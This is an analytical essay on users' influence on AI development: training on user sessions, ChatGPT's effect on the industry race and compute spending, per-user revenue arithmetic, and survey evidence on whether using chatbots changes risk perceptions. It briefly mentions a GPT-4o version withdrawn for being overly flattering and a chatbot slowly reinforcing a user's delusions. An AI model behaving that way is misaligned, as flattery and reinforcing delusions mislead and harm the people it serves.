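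User data may now matter most in coding. A session with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can contain a real program, a request to change it, the agent's attempts and some sign of whether they worked. An AI developer could turn such a session into a new checkable task that reflects the messy problems people have at work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both allow training on these sessions, and OpenAI has a separate setting that controls training on the full environment in which Codex worked. These terms don't cover business customers by default, which presumably excludes many of the most valuable examples.

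This evidence isn't enough to quantify the effect, because the companies disclose too little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out in their terms what user data they may use, but they don't publish what share of their training material comes from users. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much weight it gave to the ratings in the GPT-4o update. King and colleagues found that developers' privacy policies often lacked essential information about their practices.

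A company could settle much of the question by training the same model with and without users' chats, then comparing the two versions on difficult tasks and on people's preferences. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale with Arena's data. The large developers may well have done it privately with their own data, since they would want to know whether using the chats is worth the privacy problems.

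## Did ChatGPT's popularity speed up the race between companies?

Users can also influence AI companies that never see their conversations, because a large audience shows rivals and investors that a market exists. ChatGPT is a good test of this effect because the model was hardly new to OpenAI's API customers. The main changes in November 2022 were a free chat page and a much larger audience.

Companies racing each other may release products sooner, with less checking, or train more powerful models sooner. The evidence that ChatGPT's popularity made companies release sooner is much better than the evidence that it made them train sooner.

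### A launch that OpenAI expected few people to notice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November so quietly that many of its employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know about it. In an account quoted by Willison (2023), some of those who did know bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

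Some of the team had wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, or for a more polished product. Others, according to The New York Times, worried that a competitor would launch a chatbot first. So OpenAI already felt some competitive pressure, but the bets suggest that its staff did not foresee how much pressure the launch would put on other companies.

### How Google and Meta reacted

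Google had most of what it needed to build a rival to ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and since August 2022 it had let some members of the public try a limited version of its own chatbot, LaMDA. A January 2023 New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times, describes Google's response based on an internal slide presentation and two people who knew of the plans. A panel of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red", and the company's founders came back to review its plans. Google intended to present more than 20 new AI products that year, as well as a search engine with chatbot features.

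The presentation also described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane," which pushed the employees who review AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Google planned to let some teams review their own work and to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept. It kept accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot but set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to reduce hateful or toxic output but not necessarily prevent it. Google was speeding up even though its own analysis found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying such content.

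Fortune (2023) reported that one AI team was told in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. The code red led to dozens of projects, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

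Meta had released a similar chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, says people found Blenderbot boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta had also withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism. Neither release set off a race, but after ChatGPT became popular, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Rivals had known for some time that such a chatbot was possible, so they were evidently reacting to the size of ChatGPT's audience.

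These reports come from people inside the companies and from a planning document, so they are good evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of harm. Nobody has identified a dangerous product that the Green Lane let through but a slower review would have stopped.

Some of the pressure predated ChatGPT. Google employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to the search engine, and several of the company's best-known researchers had recently left to start their own companies. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If he was right, the public might have had a Google chatbot at about the same time even without ChatGPT, although companies often miss such dates.

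*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes how Google reacted to ChatGPT by becoming less willing to publish its research, a change that a former researcher compared to going from "peacetime" to "wartime". This secrecy may have slowed other developers down, but it also leaves outside safety researchers with less to study. Google also merged its two main AI laboratories, which presumably helped its own progress.

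### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper published by CSET in October 2023, connects these events to the problem of trust between companies. It discusses "costly signals", which are promises or actions that others can believe because the company would lose something if it didn't follow through. An AI company that only announces that it cares about safety gives up nothing, so its rivals have little reason to slow down.

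When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a system card, a long account of the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but the paper argues that ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. In the meantime, competitors had tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. The main example is Google's Green Lane. The paper finds this strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

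Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so this criticism came from someone with some responsibility for the company. But the paper's description of Google closely matches press reports from January 2023, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The other signal was Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company had a first version that spring and chose to use it for safety research. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, says the company finished the chatbot that summer, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. NDTV reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said again in 2026 that he had feared starting "an arms race" that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. Waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which is why CSET's paper treats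 the delay as a more credible signal than a document.

The race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it wasn't clear-cut. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. If a popular Claude would have set off the same reaction as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by between three and eight months.

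Claude's case also helps show what might have happened without ChatGPT. At least one competitor had a comparable chatbot ready before November 2022, and Google was close, so another company had the technology to launch one soon. But these companies were holding back, partly out of caution and partly, in Google's case, for fear of bad publicity. Without ChatGPT, a comparable launch might therefore have come later than the technology allowed, though a delay of years seems unlikely. Former Google researchers were already running start-ups such as Character.AI, and by January 2023 You.com and Perplexity were offering search through a chatbot.

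### What OpenAI's forecasters advised

OpenAI considered the danger of a race before it released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 System Card* uses the term "acceleration risk" for the possibility that competition will lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. The company hired forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

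OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after six months of safety work, without the additional delay. The card doesn't give the size of the predicted effects, so it's hard to judge how much difference the delay would have made. It describes this kind of forecasting as experimental.

The card adds that OpenAI had learned from recent releases that quiet launches may do little to prevent acceleration, particularly when a new ability is easy for people to try. This presumably refers to ChatGPT, which launched with very little publicity. Even if a developer limits its own announcements, users can still tell their friends about a product.

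### Did developers train bigger models sooner?

One way to test whether the race affected capabilities is to look at training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, because more compute generally produces a more capable model. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models and hardware, estimates that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If ChatGPT had made developers train much larger models, the growth rate should have risen after 2022. The estimate for the period from February 2022 is hardly different, at 4.4-fold a year.

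GPT-4 fits the older trend well, but it isn't evidence of ChatGPT's effect either way. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since August 2022, so it had chosen the model's size well before the public tried the chatbot. Gemini Ultra, which Google unveiled in December 2023, is a better test. If the trend from GPT-3 had continued at fourfold growth a year, the largest model that month would have used about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. At fivefold growth, it would have used about 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10²⁵. A year after its code red, Google had trained a model only about two months ahead of the slower trend and about four months behind the faster one.

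However, the estimate for growth since February 2022 is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI writes that it can't rule out an acceleration. If ChatGPT's success increased growth from fourfold to sixfold a year, then by May 2024, 18 months after its release, the largest models had 1.8 times as much training compute as they would otherwise have had. At the old rate of growth, developers would have needed another five months to reach that level. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to anyone who wants more time for safety research, but it could easily go undetected in these data.

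ChatGPT might also have had an effect even though growth stayed steady, because each step along the trend costs more than the last. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that training Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million. He expected that year's leading models to cost about $1 billion each, and the next generation about $10 billion if the trend continued. A laboratory without a popular product would have had trouble raising that much. ChatGPT may have brought in money that kept the trend from slowing, in which case its effect would have grown over time while the growth rate stayed the same.

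### The surge in chip sales

Sales of AI chips provide stronger evidence of a change. According to estimates Epoch AI published in October 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that the surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that Nvidia's new H100 chip led it.

The size of ChatGPT's effect depends on how fast sales would have grown without it, which nobody knows. The table divides the sixfold growth by three possible values for growth without ChatGPT, then shows how long growth of 2.5-fold a year would take to make up the difference.

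| Growth in 2023 without ChatGPT (assumed) | How much sooner capacity arrived because of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | about 11 months |
| 4-fold | about 5 months |
| 6-fold | no sooner |

The first row probably overstates ChatGPT's effect. Nvidia had already announced the H100 in March 2022, and because each one is several times faster than the chip it replaced, computing power would have risen quickly even if customers had bought no more chips than before. Some of the effect was also due to GPT-4, a much better model that would have impressed investors on its own. The third row also seems wrong, because it would be true only if Google and Microsoft had planned the whole increase before they knew there was demand for chatbots.

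More chips don't necessarily lead to more capable models, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs many chips to answer them, and those chips can't be used for training at the same time.

Spending has since risen far above its 2023 level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the same quarter. Companies are evidently spending based on what they expect AI to earn later.

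ChatGPT's early popularity probably helped create those expectations. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI, and investors could see that growth. But Anthropic's computing costs have been rising faster than OpenAI's, fourfold a year compared with threefold, even though far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, so by 2026, at least, a company could raise enormous sums without a mass audience.

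ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100 reached customers within about six months of one another, so sales data can't separate their effects. Budgets set before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be more useful. If Google and Microsoft disclosed how many chips they had planned to buy in the following year, outsiders could compare those plans with their actual purchases. The companies would then only have to explain the difference.

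### DeepSeek's week at the top

A second chatbot became popular in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January, and within about a week its free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor "invigorating" and promised to bring some releases forward.

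This looks a lot like 2022, when an unexpected success also drew a hurried reply from a larger rival. It also partly fits a prediction in OpenAI's system card that GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by increasing demand for competing products there, though DeepSeek found many of its users in the United States as well.

Competitors learned from ChatGPT's success that the public wanted a chatbot. They already knew this by 2025, when DeepSeek showed that a company with fewer advanced chips could come close to OpenAI's o1 at low cost. DeepSeek also published its model's weights and a description of its training, so rivals could have learned what it had achieved even if nobody had downloaded the app. It's hard to tell how much they were reacting to DeepSeek's users and how much to its research.

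There is also little sign that DeepSeek's popularity caused the large investments of 2025. Microsoft said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres in its financial year, and on 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced a plan worth up to $500 billion. Both announcements came before the app reached the top of the chart. OpenAI released its o3-mini model at the end of the month, but that was roughly when it had said in December that it would.

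OpenAI had its own "code red" in December 2025, when Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman promised staff in a memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. Nobody can train a leading model in a week, so the new model must already have been nearly finished. A rival's success can change a launch date or what staff work on within days, but any effect on the size of models takes much longer and is harder to detect.

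### What one paying user adds

We can estimate one person's share of this. Someone who pays $20 a month, the usual price of a standard chatbot subscription, spends $240 a year.

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, about double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). By the end of November it had reached about $50 billion, about 20% below the company's target, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın gelir artışı yavaşladı* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a loss of $21 billion for 2025. If the whole loss came from spending, OpenAI spent about $34 billion that year.

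| Yearly total | Amount | $240 subscriptions needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, at the rate of late November 2026 | about $50 billion | 208 million |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | about $34 billion | 142 million |
| Anthropic's spending on computing, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 167 million |

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $240, the price of a year's subscription, roughly every 0.15 seconds. Its shortfall against the November target is about $12.5 billion a year, which equals 52 million subscriptions.

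Money can also be converted into time. If a company's spending grows by a factor *g* every year, an addition that is a small fraction *f* of the total lets it reach any given level of spending sooner by about:

time gained in years = *f* / ln *g*

For a Claude subscriber, *f* is $240 divided by $40 billion, or six billionths, and *g* is 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the subscriber brings Anthropic's spending forward by about 4.3 billionths of a year, or 0.14 seconds.

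This calculation assumes that the whole fee pays for computing that helps to develop new models. It probably overstates the effect on AI development, because some of the fee pays for answering the subscriber's own questions, and a person who cancels may subscribe to a competitor. But it also leaves out the investment that revenue attracts, which would make the effect larger. CSET pointed out that OpenAI had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing when its revenue was about $13 billion a year. Even if every dollar from a subscriber drew in another ten from investors, though, the total gain would be about 1.5 seconds.

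### What a free user adds

OpenAI loses money on a typical free ChatGPT user if an answer costs more than about a tenth of a cent to produce. In 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and handled 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 1,100 messages per user per year, while advertising revenue was at most about a dollar per user per year. If an answer costs half a cent, which is only an assumption, a free user costs $5.70 a year and OpenAI loses about $4.70.

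OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. That averages about $12.50 per weekly user, but most of the revenue came from the minority who subscribed.

A free user also adds one to the user count that the company reports, which investors and journalists follow. In late July, Hess (2026) noted in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that OpenAI had meant to pass a billion by the end of 2025. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) also reported the missed target. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to a billion about ten months later. It gained nearly 700,000 users a day, so one extra account would have brought the milestone forward by about an eighth of a second.

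OpenAI's fundraising gives an upper estimate of how much money each user helps it raise. According to Fortune, the company was relying in December 2025 on raising another $100 billion. If investors had cared only about the number of users, each of the 800 million would have been worth $125 to OpenAI, far more than the $4.70 a free user costs in a year. Investors also look at revenue and the quality of the models, so the real figure must be much lower. It could still be more than $4.70, so a free user might speed up capabilities slightly even while losing the company money.

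Larger customers and organised groups have more influence. By the same formula, a business that spends $1 million a year on Claude brings Anthropic's spending forward by about nine minutes. If a million subscribers cancelled together without switching to a competitor, they would delay it by about a day and a half.

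## Does using AI make people more aware of its risks?

OpenAI's argument that gradual release lets people experience AI's downsides works only if using AI teaches them something about its risks. But "awareness of risk" can mean several things. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a book title learns about one of its limits. She may also worry that AI will take the translating job she is training for, or that it will harm society or even humanity. One kind of awareness can rise while another falls. After a month of use, she might trust the chatbot's facts less but also be less afraid of AI in general, because a program that invents book titles doesn't seem very dangerous.

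### What happened when researchers had people use a chatbot

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the largest of the experiments, which took place in Britain in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged a random 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated document. Participants then answered questions about AI and politics. The typical participant finished everything in about 28 minutes.

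The researchers preregistered a prediction that people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. On average, neither happened. Users were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the other group to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them, or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. With about 500 people in each group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the true effects could range from near zero to about 15 points.

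On average, using ChatGPT did not change how many people expected to lose their job, either to a machine or to someone more skilled with technology. However, among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to a more skilled person, compared with 6% of those who worked unaided. Among graduates, the share was slightly lower for users (8% compared with 11%), which could easily be chance. People without a degree who have just seen how useful ChatGPT is may reasonably start to worry about colleagues who know how to get more out of it. But the researchers compared many subgroups, and a few such differences will turn up by chance.

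ChatGPT users were also more supportive of some kinds of government help for workers. The clearest change was in support for retraining programmes, and it came entirely from men, whose support rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The journal version of the study, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), also emphasises this kind of policy. The researchers attribute the change to users expecting to gain from AI themselves but thinking that other people might lose. If that is right, using ChatGPT increased one kind of concern about society while reducing the fear that AI threatens humanity. They didn't preregister this explanation, so it needs a separate test.

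Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, looked more directly at what people learn about a model. They ran an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had hardly any experience with chatbots. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did became less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical and realistic about its abilities. They were less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine. Their views on more speculative uses of AI and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

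This experiment is the best direct evidence that use can teach people about a model's limits. It is weaker evidence that use does not change their wider views, because it was small. If the two groups were equal in size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 13 points in the share of people who agree with a statement, so an effect as large as the ones in the British experiment could have gone unnoticed.

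A longer study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), had 52 students in Singapore talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening, from Monday to Friday. In another week, the same students wrote a diary instead. Their general attitudes to AI were about the same after both weeks, but after the week of conversations they rated it as more empathetic and more alive. This suggests a less realistic view of AI, if the chatbot's warmth is only a writing style it learned in training. The students used GPT-4o between March and June 2025, so a few may have talked to the overly flattering version that OpenAI withdrew that April.

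The design makes a lasting change in attitudes hard to detect. The researchers didn't measure the students' views beforehand. About half of the students talked to ChatGPT in the first week and kept the diary in the second, after a break of only two days. If the conversations had a lasting effect on their views, those students would have carried the new views into the diary week, which would have shrunk the difference between the weeks.

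### How far these results apply today

Both 2023 experiments used models that are now very old. People who learned that spring how often GPT-3.5 made mistakes were right at the time, but some of what they learned was out of date within a year or two. An agent that completes a long task by itself may also make a very different impression from a chatbot that tidies up an email. Haslberger's team says in University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) that its results reflect AI as it was in mid-2023, and that people may become more worried about their own jobs as companies use more powerful systems.

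The choice of tasks probably mattered too. The British tasks were meant to demonstrate what ChatGPT could do, and the vast majority of those who used it rated it as useful. If one task had been to find five academic sources on an unfamiliar subject, ChatGPT would quite possibly have made some up, and participants who noticed might have left with a lower opinion of AI. Half an hour is also too short to encounter the rarer failures described earlier, such as a chatbot slowly reinforcing someone's delusions.

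The British sample excluded people who had never signed up for ChatGPT, including those who had refused on principle. This exclusion matters less because 23% of the participants said they never used their accounts and only 30% used them every week. The results were similar without the frequent users. Haslberger and colleagues suspect that complete beginners would react more strongly, because even the control group already had some idea of what ChatGPT could do.

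A more informative experiment would give a current agent to a random half of a large group of non-users for several months, then ask participants how worried they were and test whether they could predict the agent's mistakes. If researchers measure only worry, they can't tell whether a calmer person has learned something or just finds the agent likeable.

### Why a useful tool seems safer

Research on other technologies suggests why half an hour of AI help with an email could make someone less afraid of what AI might do to humanity. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) write that people who see a technology as beneficial also tend to see it as less risky. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI might do over the next decade. Perceived benefits and risks together accounted for nearly all the differences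 in how positively people rated the statements, and benefits had the larger influence. The perceived likelihood of a development had no significant effect.

If the same thing happens when people try a chatbot, they can come to see AI as less dangerous without learning anything about its dangers. ChatGPT's ability to write an email is no evidence about whether a much more capable system would be safe. But many people got their first ideas about AI from films, and talking to a chatbot may correct them. People who become less worried have become less aware of the risks only if their worry was justified. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore interpret the British result in opposite ways, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement.

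### American opinion since 2021

The public as a whole has become more worried about AI while its use has spread. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by year, and *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the exact dates.

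| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT had passed a million users by then, but that number is tiny compared with the adult population of the United States, so the survey still works well as a baseline. (The 2021 question was worded a little differently.) Nearly the whole increase came in the following seven and a half months. During that time, Bing's chatbot also had hostile conversations with users, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent AI researchers issued public warnings.

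Users' own experience can't explain much of that jump. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 33% of adults had used a chatbot by the summer of 2024, a year after the jump. Even if all of them had started by August 2023 and only users had changed their minds, concern among users would have had to rise by about 42 points to raise the national figure by 14. The experiments from that spring and summer found a small change in the opposite direction. Most of the jump must have come from what people heard about AI.

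Since then, use has grown a great deal, and by February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots. But the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was almost the same in 2026 as in 2024.

Although the total held steady, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Use grew quickly among both younger and older adults. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that between April and November 2025 personal use of AI rose from 54% to 73% among adults under 30, and from 50% to 66% among people aged 45 to 59. The age bands and dates don't match Pew's exactly, but it's hard to see how using AI could be the main reason concern rose in one group and fell in the other.

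Worry about jobs is a more likely reason, at least for young adults. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also shows opinion of AI worsening, though it had improved in earlier years. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the last year. Over two years, the share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, so Americans at least don't feel that their worries come from ignorance.

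Gallup's and Pew's results can differ because they ask different questions. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it does equal amounts of harm and good, the answer 52% of Gallup's respondents gave in 2026. People can also be both excited and concerned. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents said they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% said they were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. A user who becomes more excited may therefore change her answer to Pew's question while staying just as worried.

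The United States isn't unusual in this respect. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*, a 2025 Pew survey found that concern outweighed excitement in every country it covered except Israel and South Korea.

### Are users less worried than other people?

People who often use AI are more optimistic about it than people who don't. In a November 2025 NORC poll, 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it in their personal lives. 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of non-users.

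However, the difference depends a lot on which risk people are asked about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. It counts people who used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month as heavy users, and those who used it less often as light users. The first five rows of the table show how many expect AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

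| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

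Heavy users of AI are much less pessimistic than non-users about its effect on education, where many of them have presumably found it helpful, but they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Users can't learn from a chatbot's good answers what happens to their conversations afterwards or whether employers will hire fewer people next year. Most heavy users also want more regulation, so wider use is unlikely to make the public oppose it.

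The margins of error are about 6 points for heavy users and 8 for non-users. Some of the gaps also change from one survey to the next. In Annenberg's previous survey, in February and March, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users were pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. Heavy users were less pessimistic in both surveys.

That earlier survey also asked people how worried they were about losing their own jobs or working hours to AI. Among people with a job, roughly 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, but the survey had so few non-users that these differences mean little. Across all respondents, worry rises with use, from 26% of non-users to 31% of heavy users, but 43% of the non-users weren't working, compared with 26% of the heavy users. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, finds that among people who worry about everyone's jobs, heavy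 users are more likely than light users to worry about their own. Annenberg's figures weakly support this.

### Did using AI make them more optimistic?

NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence. The gap in confidence between users and non-users could also be a selection effect, in which optimists are more likely to start using AI. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Pew's data, notes that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots cite a lack of interest.

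To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what people thought before they started using AI. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,899 people in Denmark about AI in healthcare in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024. By then, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT.

| | Saw mainly benefits, 2022 | Saw mainly benefits, 2024 | Saw mainly risks, 2022 | Saw mainly risks, 2024 |
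|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Had not used it | 35.1% | 29.3% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits in AI. The gap between the same two groups was already 26 points in 2022, before any of them could have tried ChatGPT, so the 2024 gap is not evidence that using it made people more positive. Both groups became more negative by the same number of points between the two surveys.

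The researchers think using ChatGPT had some effect, because they compared people who had given the same answer in 2022. Among those who had been unsure, 29% of later users and 14% of non-users came to see mainly benefits. Among those who had already seen mainly benefits, 71% of later users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users. These differences are consistent with the equal declines in the table, since far more of the users began with a favourable view they could lose. Selection may still explain part of the differences. Among people who answer "don't know", someone who reads about new technology every day is more likely than someone who doesn't to try ChatGPT and to end up liking AI. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but they had no measure of interest in technology.

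The Danish participants were 65 years old on average, nearly half had diabetes, and only 13% of the users used ChatGPT often, so the study provides little evidence about young or heavy users. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed a much smaller group, 114 people, for over a year. By the end, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI, but their negative attitudes to it had weakened from 3.45 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and their positive ones from 3.84 to 3.65. Perhaps people think less about a tool, including its risks, once using it becomes a habit. The study can't establish this because it had no comparison group of people who used AI less.

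### How users can become calmer while the public becomes more worried

Using AI could slightly calm users even as national concern rises sharply, because news about AI also reaches people who never use it. Pew measured concern at 38% in December 2022. Suppose news and other outside influences added 18 points across the whole population by 2026, while using a chatbot lowered concern by 8 points, roughly the size of the effects in the British experiment, among the 49% of adults who use one. National concern would then be 38 + 18 − (0.49 × 8), or about 52%, which is what Pew found. Other combinations would fit equally well. A calming effect of this size would be hard to detect in the polls. Chatbot use grew by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, which would lower national concern by only 1.3 points, less than Pew's margin of error.

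News coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's launch. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of news articles mentioning AI tripled in Switzerland. Another study, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found more anxious headlines after the launch in the major newspapers it examined.

Baumann and colleagues also surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a different 1,500 in the summer of 2023. They asked about seven situations in which AI might help to make a decision or make it alone. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share in favour of leaving the decision entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The questions were about decisions made by organisations, which few people could have judged from their own experience with a chatbot. The timing fits an effect of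 news coverage, but the surveys were 17 months apart, and other events in between could also have contributed.

A more recent change in opinion also had little to do with use. Between Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, taken about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among both light and heavy users. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the change didn't come from questioning different people. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

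Other people's use of AI can also worry non-users directly. A teacher who has never opened ChatGPT may still have to mark essays it wrote, and a parent may worry about a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night. An experiment that compares users with non-users won't measure this effect.

A person who starts using AI probably becomes slightly less worried about AI in general. ChatGPT's release, however, probably made the public more worried, mostly because of the attention it attracted. Supporters of early release count this as a benefit because they think it improved public debate and policy. Some of the worry would presumably have arisen anyway once a rival launched a popular chatbot.

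### Reading about risks instead

Telling people about a particular danger seems to do more to make them take it seriously than giving them a chatbot does. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits.

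Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it. They remained just as worried about present problems, although critics had feared that such warnings would distract people from them. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about bias, disinformation and lost jobs than about threats to humanity.

Reading about catastrophic risk increased concern about it, while using ChatGPT reduced that concern in the British experiment. The two results can't be compared precisely because the questions and participants differed. Headlines can raise concern about real or exaggerated dangers, and readers usually can't check which they are. Someone who uses a chatbot can at least test whether it makes the mistakes people say it makes.

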